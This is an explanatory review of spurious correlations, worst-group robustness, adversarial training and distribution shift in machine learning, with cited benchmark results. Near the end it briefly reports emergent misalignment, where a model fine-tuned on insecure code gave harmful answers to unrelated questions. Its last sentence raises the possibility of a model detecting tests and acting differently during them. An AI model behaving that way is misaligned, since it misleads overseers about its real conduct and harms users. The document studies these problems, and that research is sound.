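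Stopping training when worst-class accuracy is highest lost only 1.8 points, and it needs no group labels. It may work because a rare group can make up a larger share of its class than of the whole dataset. In CelebA, blond men are 0.85% of the training images but 5.7% of the images labelled "blond", so a 50-point drop in accuracy on them lowers average accuracy by 0.4 points and blond-class accuracy by 2.9. That signal is still fairly weak, and on CelebA this rule lost 5.0 points. The rule should work less well for a group that is equally rare in every class.

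Tuning can also change how good a method looks. JTT ("just train twice") trains a network, then trains again with more weight on the examples the network got wrong. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists its worst-group accuracy as 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, without any group labels, it reached 71.2% and 48.3%, and did worse than ERM on CelebA. *Let Samples Speak* classifies JTT as a method without group labels, but such methods usually train without them and still use them to choose settings, which probably explains much of the difference.

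Even with group labels, a validation set can contain too few images from the smallest group to measure its accuracy precisely. The smallest CheXpert group has 506 of 167,093 training images, so a validation set of 22,280 with the same proportions would contain about 67. At 75% accuracy, the standard error is about five points. If a developer compares 16 equally good settings and the errors in their measured accuracies are independent, the best one will look about nine points better than it is, on average. The true figure is smaller because the models are all tested on the same images, so the errors aren't fully independent. But a long search can still overfit the validation set. Worst-class accuracy has the advantage of being measured on many more images.

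### Finding the groups automatically

Li and colleagues try to recover the groups from the features of an ERM network. They compute the mean feature vector of each class and assign an example to the minority if it lies closer to another class's mean than to its own. They then average the minority and majority means within each class to get a centre that doesn't depend on the groups' sizes. Finally, they rescale the features to bring examples closer to these centres and train a new last layer on balanced samples from the two inferred groups.

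A simple model shows when this can work. The label y and the spurious attribute a are both 1 or −1, a equals y with probability ρ, and the input is (Ba, y, noise), where B is the strength of the spurious feature. The mean of class y is then ((2ρ − 1)By, y, 0). A minority example lies closer to the wrong mean if

(2ρ − 1)B² > 1

B must exceed 1.05 when ρ = 0.95 and 2.24 when ρ = 0.6. The method therefore finds the minority only when the spurious feature is strong, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge.

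| Dataset | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | New method, average | New method, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.7% | 91.1% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 47.2% | 88.7% | 84.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.1% | 68.1% | 80.4% | 73.1% |
| CivilComments | 92.3% | 57.1% | 87.2% | 79.5% |
| CheXpert | 89.8% | 31.2% | 81.9% | 70.2% |

Li and colleagues tested the last version of each network, so group labels didn't affect when training stopped. But they fit the feature transformation on validation data, which ERM doesn't train on. The Waterbirds validation set is also much better balanced than the training set, so some of the gain there may come from better data.

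Accuracy on the worst group improves a great deal on four of the five datasets, but average accuracy falls on all five. On CelebA, it falls by almost seven points. If blond men are the worst group both with and without the method, the method mislabels roughly twenty more photographs of other people for each additional blond man it labels correctly. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

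### Penalising the spurious direction

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to group DRO. The method computes the mean features of each group during training. The difference between the means for two backgrounds within a class gives a spurious direction, and the difference between the means for two classes on the same background gives a core direction. The penalty increases as the last layer relies more on the spurious direction and decreases as it relies more on the core one.

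They justify this with a model in which the features of each group follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread, and the minority groups are almost absent from training. Let S and C be the distances between the group means along the spurious and core directions, as seen by the classifier and measured in standard deviations of its output. In the usual case, where the minority does worst,

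worst-group error = Φ(S/2 − C/2)

and the majority's error is Φ(−S/2 − C/2). With S = 1 and C = 3, these errors are 15.9% and 2.3%. If the penalty reduces S to zero without changing C, both become 6.7%. When the minority makes up 5% of the data, average error then rises from 3.0% to 6.7%. The formulas describe whole distributions and not a finite training set, so this cost to the average doesn't depend on overfitting. The spurious feature really does help on most inputs.

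The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, against 78.6% and 89.0% for group DRO. Park and colleagues took these group DRO figures from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. Li and colleagues list group DRO at 91.4% on Waterbirds, which would eliminate the method's gain of almost 13 points. The comparison on coloured digits is fairer because Park and colleagues ran their own baselines. There, the method beat group DRO by at most about two points when the colour matched the label in 80 to 95% of training images, but by 17 points when it matched in 99%.

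The method needs group labels in training, but Park and colleagues also tested it with inferred groups, again on coloured digits. Its accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 68.2% for group DRO with inferred groups. The standard deviations were 5.5 and 7.0 points, so this is weak evidence of an advantage. The inferred groups matched the true ones more than 95% of the time, but groups may be much harder to infer from photographs.

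### Smoothing adversarial training

Early stopping ends adversarial training before the network memorises its hardest images. Other remedies let training continue but make memorising harder or less useful.

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the parameters alongside the ones that SGD updates:

θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ

The developer then uses θ̄ as the finished model. With τ = 0.995, the average covers about the last 200 steps. Each step adjusts the parameters to fit the images in one batch. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to single batches and keeps the changes that many batches share. Averaging should help less with an image that the network memorised thousands of steps ago, because every version in the average has also memorised it.

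Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the parameters as well as the images. If L_adv is the adversarial training loss, it looks for

min over θ of [max over v with ‖v‖ ≤ γ‖θ‖ of L_adv(θ + v)]

At each step, the computer perturbs the images, moves the parameters a short distance to raise the loss, and computes the gradient there. It then uses that gradient to update the original parameters. Near a minimum with curvature h, a move of length r raises the loss by about ½hr². With r = 0.1, this is 0.01 if h = 2 but 1 if h = 200. Training therefore favours flat minima over steep ones with the same loss. A network that fits an odd image only through precise parameter values probably sits at a steep minimum, so training discourages this kind of memorising.

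The loss-raising method of Yu and colleagues, a variant of this idea, almost eliminated robust overfitting. This is good evidence that perturbing the parameters limits robust overfitting, but not that flatness is the reason, because rescaling the parameters of many networks can change the curvature without changing the outputs.

Data augmentation instead changes the images randomly, for example by shifting, mirroring or masking them. The network then rarely trains on exactly the same pixels twice, so memorising an accidental detail in one place helps it less. But the altered copies still show the same 50,000 objects, which may be why masking and blending images did worse than early stopping in experiments by Rice and colleagues.

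### Training on generated images

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. Researchers train one on the CIFAR-10 training set, then use it to generate millions of new labelled images for adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) collects results for up to 50 million generated images. The last row of the table comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). All the networks are WideResNets, and the numbers give their depth and width.

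| Generated images | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | 28-10 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| 20 million | 28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million | 94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks given more images also trained for longer, and the last two are larger, so not all of the improvement comes from the data. Still, no other remedy for robust overfitting produces gains nearly as large.

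Generated images limit overfitting because the network trains on each one only a few times. In Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling runs, it trained on almost every image just once. The loss on each new batch is therefore measured on fresh data, so there is no generalisation gap on the generator's own distribution. Generated images still differ from real ones, which is a form of distribution shift. This shift can evidently be small, since a network trained only on generated images reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack on the real test set.

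The generator helps even though it learned from the same 50,000 photographs. The lower bound by Schmidt and colleagues covers every procedure that uses only the original examples, so in their model of the data, training a generator first couldn't make up for the shortage of examples. The gains on CIFAR-10 suggest that ordinary adversarial training falls well short of such a limit and leaves much of the information in its training images unused.

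Huang and colleagues also improved robustness by training the classifier so that its features on attacked images resembled the diffusion model's internal features for the same images. Without generated images in the training data, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.27% to 57.71% and clean accuracy by more than four points. With 20 million generated images, robust accuracy rose by only about half a point. Using features from a classifier trained on noisy images instead made robustness worse, so learning to generate images seems to matter.

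On ImageNet, which already has over a million training images, the gains from generated data are smaller. Huang and colleagues added four million generated images without changing the architecture. Accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 4/255, rose from 49.40% to 54.34% for one network and from 51.62% to 54.88% for another.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million images from generators of different quality, and fitted the formula

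L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the test loss, which mixes clean and adversarial loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. A, B, α, β and E are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Better images lower E. In one of the fits, E is 0.56 for one of the best generators and would be 0.48 for a perfect one. More images from the same generator can't make up that difference.

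The fit also helps in deciding how to split a fixed amount of compute between network size and dataset size. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so 100 times as much compute calls for roughly nine times the parameters and eleven times the images. Earlier work had used networks that were too large. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69%, while a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same compute.

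With further scaling, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is predicted to level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data, whereas the best network in the experiments used a little over 10²¹. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the experiments and assumes that training methods don't improve, so it is better evidence that scaling alone is impractical than that 90% is the exact limit.

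Some independent evidence supports a limit of this kind. Three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. If people would classify all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like a different one. Without these, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

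This weakens the earlier argument that attacks at this limit never change an image's correct label. Although such an attack can't turn one training photograph into another, it can apparently make a small, blurry horse look like something else. The share of invalid images is uncertain because the study is small and its raters were hardly neutral.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record without further adversarial training. The method removes small deviations of a trained network's features from their means, which contribute little to clean accuracy but can be exploited by an attacker. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. In July 2026, Bunzel still found these two models at the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. The newest model listed there dated from 2024, which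 may reflect less interest in the leaderboard as well as slower progress. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that larger networks are generally more robust on ImageNet too.

### The price of robustness

Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons use only a similar architecture, and with exact matches the gap on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points. A shortage of data probably explains part of the drop in accuracy, since clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 both rose as researchers added generated images. On ImageNet, however, the most robust model has 78.80% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary one has 91.0%.

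Adversarial training also takes a lot of compute. Using an attack with one step instead of ten cuts the gradient calculations per update from eleven to two, but it risks catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness against stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs. With a safeguard, it did not collapse in any of four runs and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The only method that did better in the same benchmark was a multi-step method that apparently includes weight averaging and used several times as much compute.

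## What happens when deployment data differ from the training data?

The remedies in the last section are mostly meant to improve performance on new data from the training distribution. Deployment data can differ from that distribution because the groups appear in different proportions or because the examples within a group change.

### New proportions

Deployment accuracy, like average test accuracy, is the sum of each group's share p_g times the model's accuracy A_g within it. Suppose a model is right on 95% of fresh majority examples and 40% of fresh minority examples. With shares of 99% and 1%, its accuracy is

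0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 40% = 94.45%

If the shares move to 70% and 30%, its accuracy is

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 40% = 78.5%

The model and its accuracy within each group haven't changed. The 15.95-point drop in overall accuracy is the change in the minority's share (29 points) times the accuracy gap between the groups (55 points). A developer who knows the group accuracies and the new shares can predict this drop exactly.

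Often nobody knows in advance what share of the deployment data each subgroup will make up. For this case, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) propose a check in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. The developer chooses attributes, such as age and race, and a minimum share α. The method predicts the model's loss from these attributes, then averages the predicted loss over the fraction α of the data where it is highest. This gives the worst average loss in any subpopulation that is defined by these attributes and makes up at least α of the data.

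In the example above, the worst 10% of the data contains the whole minority and nine times as many majority examples, so the error there is (1 × 60% + 9 × 5%)/10 = 10.5%. A subpopulation that is 30% minority can make up at most 3.3% of the original data. The worst-case error for α = 3.3% is 21.5%, which matches the accuracy of 78.5%. One can also set a maximum acceptable error and find the smallest α that meets it. For a maximum error of 10%, the smallest α is 11%, so the model meets the limit in every subpopulation that makes up at least 11% of the data.

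The result of a subgroup check depends on which attributes the developer includes. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues found that errors varied much more across groups defined by both age and race than across groups defined by either alone.

Training for the worst known group doesn't necessarily protect an unknown one. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that there is always at least one group for which, if group DRO omits it, either ERM is already optimal for the remaining groups or some optimal solution for them does worse than ERM on the omitted group. They stress that not every omission does harm. But the result matters when the relevant groups change over time, as they did with new variants and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic.

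### Changes within a group

Write p′_g and A′_g for the shares and accuracies after a shift. The total change in accuracy is then

sum over g of (p′_g − p_g)A_g + sum over g of p′_g(A′_g − A_g)

The first sum is the effect of new proportions, and the second is the effect of changes within the groups. In the example, if a new camera also lowers minority accuracy from 40% to 20%, total accuracy falls by another 6 points, to 72.5%.

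Neither a small generalisation gap nor the privacy guarantee can rule out poor performance on photographs from a new camera, because those photographs don't come from the training distribution.

### Equal test accuracy, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the training distribution. For example, if every cow in the photographs stood on grass and every camel on sand, test accuracy couldn't show whether a network relied on the animal or the ground. Simplicity bias makes some of these models more likely than others, but chance can still affect which one training produces.

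D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use a spurious feature. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider cancerous. The marks may reflect information that isn't otherwise in the photograph, so the most accurate classifier would use them. Identically trained networks should then all share this defect, whereas underspecification can give them different defects.

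To test for this, they trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained network, BiT, 30 times. The table gives average accuracies, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. The corrupted images have the strongest corruption in the benchmark.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
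| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary test images did not reliably predict which network would do best on pixelated ones. However, accuracy fell by an average of 56 points on the pixelated images, far more than it varied between runs. Underspecification therefore explains why networks trained the same way perform differently after a shift, but not most of the drop they share.

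Ten networks for detecting eye disease in medical images differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. Their AUC varied more between networks on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, even after allowing for the smaller number of images from that camera type.

The random seed affected gender stereotypes in language models. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All versions did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. They then measured how strongly each version associated occupations with women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across versions.

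### When test accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift

Over a wider range of models, test accuracy can be a very good guide. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line*, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks. For many shifts, accuracy before and after the shift followed a straight line after a transformation:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + b

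Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, and a and b depend on the shift. The transformation stretches differences in accuracy near 0% and 100%. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, accuracies of 90% and 95% before the shift become 78% and 87% after it. When the relation is close, the ranking of models therefore stays the same, but their accuracy can still fall.

The line explained 99.7% of the variation (R² = 0.997) for CIFAR-10 models tested on a newly collected version of the test set. For satellite images from later years, with accuracy measured in the region where the model was least accurate, R² was 0.984. Changing the model size, regularisation, training length or amount of training data moved CIFAR-10 models along the line but not off it.

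These results are compatible with underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues compared networks whose test accuracies differed by about 0.1 percentage points, while Miller and colleagues compared models across a much wider range of accuracies. A line can fit that whole range closely and still not help choose between two models with the same test accuracy.

The relation also doesn't hold for some shifts. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides in which the test slides come from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals' slides ranged from about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, to 95% on the new ones. Averaging over ten training runs didn't remove this variation, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph tissue, so the shift is similar to the tinted slides example in the first section.

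Models that are more accurate before a shift in the data can be less accurate after it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels together with nuisance features, which have little to do with the label, can be enough to cause this. A model that fits wrong labels can put weight on nuisance features, and a shift in those features then causes errors.

Models with higher accuracy on the original data can do better on a shifted test set overall but worse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for subsets with this reversal, using some models to find each subset and different ones to test it. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between original and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images,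 but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000.

Such a large subset can go unnoticed because total accuracy is, as before, a weighted sum over subsets. If one model scores one point lower than another on 77% of the images but ten points higher on the other 23%, its total accuracy is still about 1.5 points higher.

Accuracy on the most misclassified images was only weakly related to original accuracy, so the subsets aren't just the hardest images. They can also be small. In a collection of sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had 6% of the images. It is also hard to describe who is affected. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. But the label for these conditions applied to 68% of the X-ray subset and 61% of all the images, a modest difference.

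Many domain generalization benchmarks may not test whether models rely on spurious features. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a distribution shift reveals this reliance. When these conditions hold, models with higher accuracy on the training distribution no longer tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted data. Most of the leading benchmarks the paper examines still show that tendency, so good results on them are weak evidence that a model doesn't rely on spurious features.

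### Fairness at a new hospital

A model may remain accurate at a new hospital but no longer treat groups equally. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and evaluating them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. It measured unfairness mainly by the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients whom the network missed. With ERM, this difference reached 30 percentage points between age groups.

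On new X-rays from Boston, several methods, including group DRO, greatly reduced the difference with little loss of AUC. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC at the other sites, but fairness was less predictable. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic attribute. In five of them, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the positive relation was weak. But fairness carried over very well for the combination of fluid around the lungs and age, where the correlation was 0.98.

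A network can become unfair when a shift in the data affects one group more than another. One network, trained on X-rays from Stanford to recognise healthy patients, wrongly labelled ill men and ill women there as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The small gap at Stanford couldn't have revealed this, because it didn't measure how much each group's error rate would change between hospitals.

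Choosing the network that was fairest in Boston was therefore not the best way to get a fair one elsewhere. Networks whose internal features contained the least information about patients' demographics had smaller differences on average at the new sites. The statistical tests behind this finding apparently compare many resamples of the same 42 settings, so their extremely small p-values make it look more certain than it is. Yang and colleagues also chose the decision threshold separately for each dataset, which a hospital could do only if it had diagnosed cases of its own.

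Later work supports testing models at each site. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) at outside hospitals, while sensitivity mostly stayed above 85%. Training on data from several centres helped. But retraining on local data may not be enough to make a model fair. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* used patients of the US Veterans Health Administration to test a model that predicts prolonged opioid use. Retraining improved the model's AUC, but disparities remained for Hispanic patients, patients with earlier opioid exposure and those with severe additional illnesses.

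### Pretrained vision models

Developers now often start from a model pretrained on broad data. CLIP, for example, learns from captioned images and can classify photographs without further training. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes that CLIP is more robust to shifts than models trained on a single dataset, but that fine-tuning often reduces its accuracy on shifted data.

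In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised one version of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.35% to 74.86%, but lowered its average accuracy on shifted test sets from 57.44% to 56.59%. The gap grew from about 6 points to 18, almost entirely because ImageNet accuracy improved. None of the other fine-tuning methods tested raised average accuracy on the shifted sets more than about half a point above the original model's.

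Broad pretraining doesn't remove spurious correlations either. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test for them in models that answer questions about images. A typical error is concluding that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, despite visible sunshine. The researchers started with the 11,225 questions out of 55,911 that GPT-4o answered wrongly. People and models then checked which errors came from a misleading cue, which left 124 questions. For each question, the researchers generated ten new images with the same cue.

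All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original images, partly because the questions were selected from GPT-4o's errors. The generated images are better evidence. OpenAI's o3, which was not used in the selection, was right on 50.0% of them, compared with 85.5% of ordinary questions. The cues may not explain all of this difference, because the ordinary questions were different. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

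Fine-tuning on the generated images raised one model's accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues it hadn't trained on, though the held-out set contained only about 25 cues. The model's overall performance fell by 14%, apparently because it had also relied on such cues to answer ordinary questions, where they usually help.

### Language models

Language models can also do worse on nonstandard varieties of a language. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested a model on dialect versions of questions it had answered correctly in standard American English. The table gives the share still answered correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

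| Variety of English | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano | 89.3% | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Appalachian | 86.8% | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| African American | 84.4% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

These figures probably overstate the harm. When a comparison includes only questions the model first answered correctly, rewording can only lower the score, and the model loses some answers it had got right by luck. Luck is less likely to explain the differences between dialects, though some dialect versions may change more words than others.

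Rewritten questions may also differ from how people really speak, so De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) used recorded conversations in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*. They found that models that could recognise the dialect didn't reliably use it in their replies. They attribute this to how pretraining and alignment data represent dialects. The experiment didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the accuracy figures.

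Safety training has the same problem because it also uses a limited set of requests. If the harmful requests in that set share an incidental feature, such as a style of wording, a model may learn to refuse requests that have that feature. It could then behave well on new requests similar to those in training but badly on unfamiliar kinds.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a similar idea to explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning causes bad behaviour elsewhere. In earlier work, a coding model fine-tuned on insecure code began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about ethics or personal advice. The paper's explanation is that the model learns a broader factor that is only correlated with the task in the fine-tuning data. Its method aims to remove the spurious part of the gradient during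 fine-tuning. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the method eliminated misaligned answers to the test questions and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. This result supports the explanation by suggesting that the task and the bad behaviour are largely separable, but other questions might still reveal misalignment.

A developer can't always rely on a model's uncertainty as a warning of errors. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) points out that a model that relies on a strong shortcut can remain highly confident in a wrong answer, so methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs often miss the error.

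Proportions also matter in fine-tuning, including when a weaker model supervises a stronger one, which researchers study as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses a weak teacher that learns from a small labelled dataset, then labels a larger one for a strong student. In the paper's linear model, the student always outperforms the teacher, given enough examples, if the minority group has the same share in both datasets. If the shares differ, the student may not outperform the teacher even with unlimited examples, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows. Experiments on Waterbirds and other image datasets were consistent with these findings. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident improved the results without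 using group labels.

A model can also behave worse in deployment than in testing if it detects tests and acts differently during them. This cause is separate from the distribution shifts described above.
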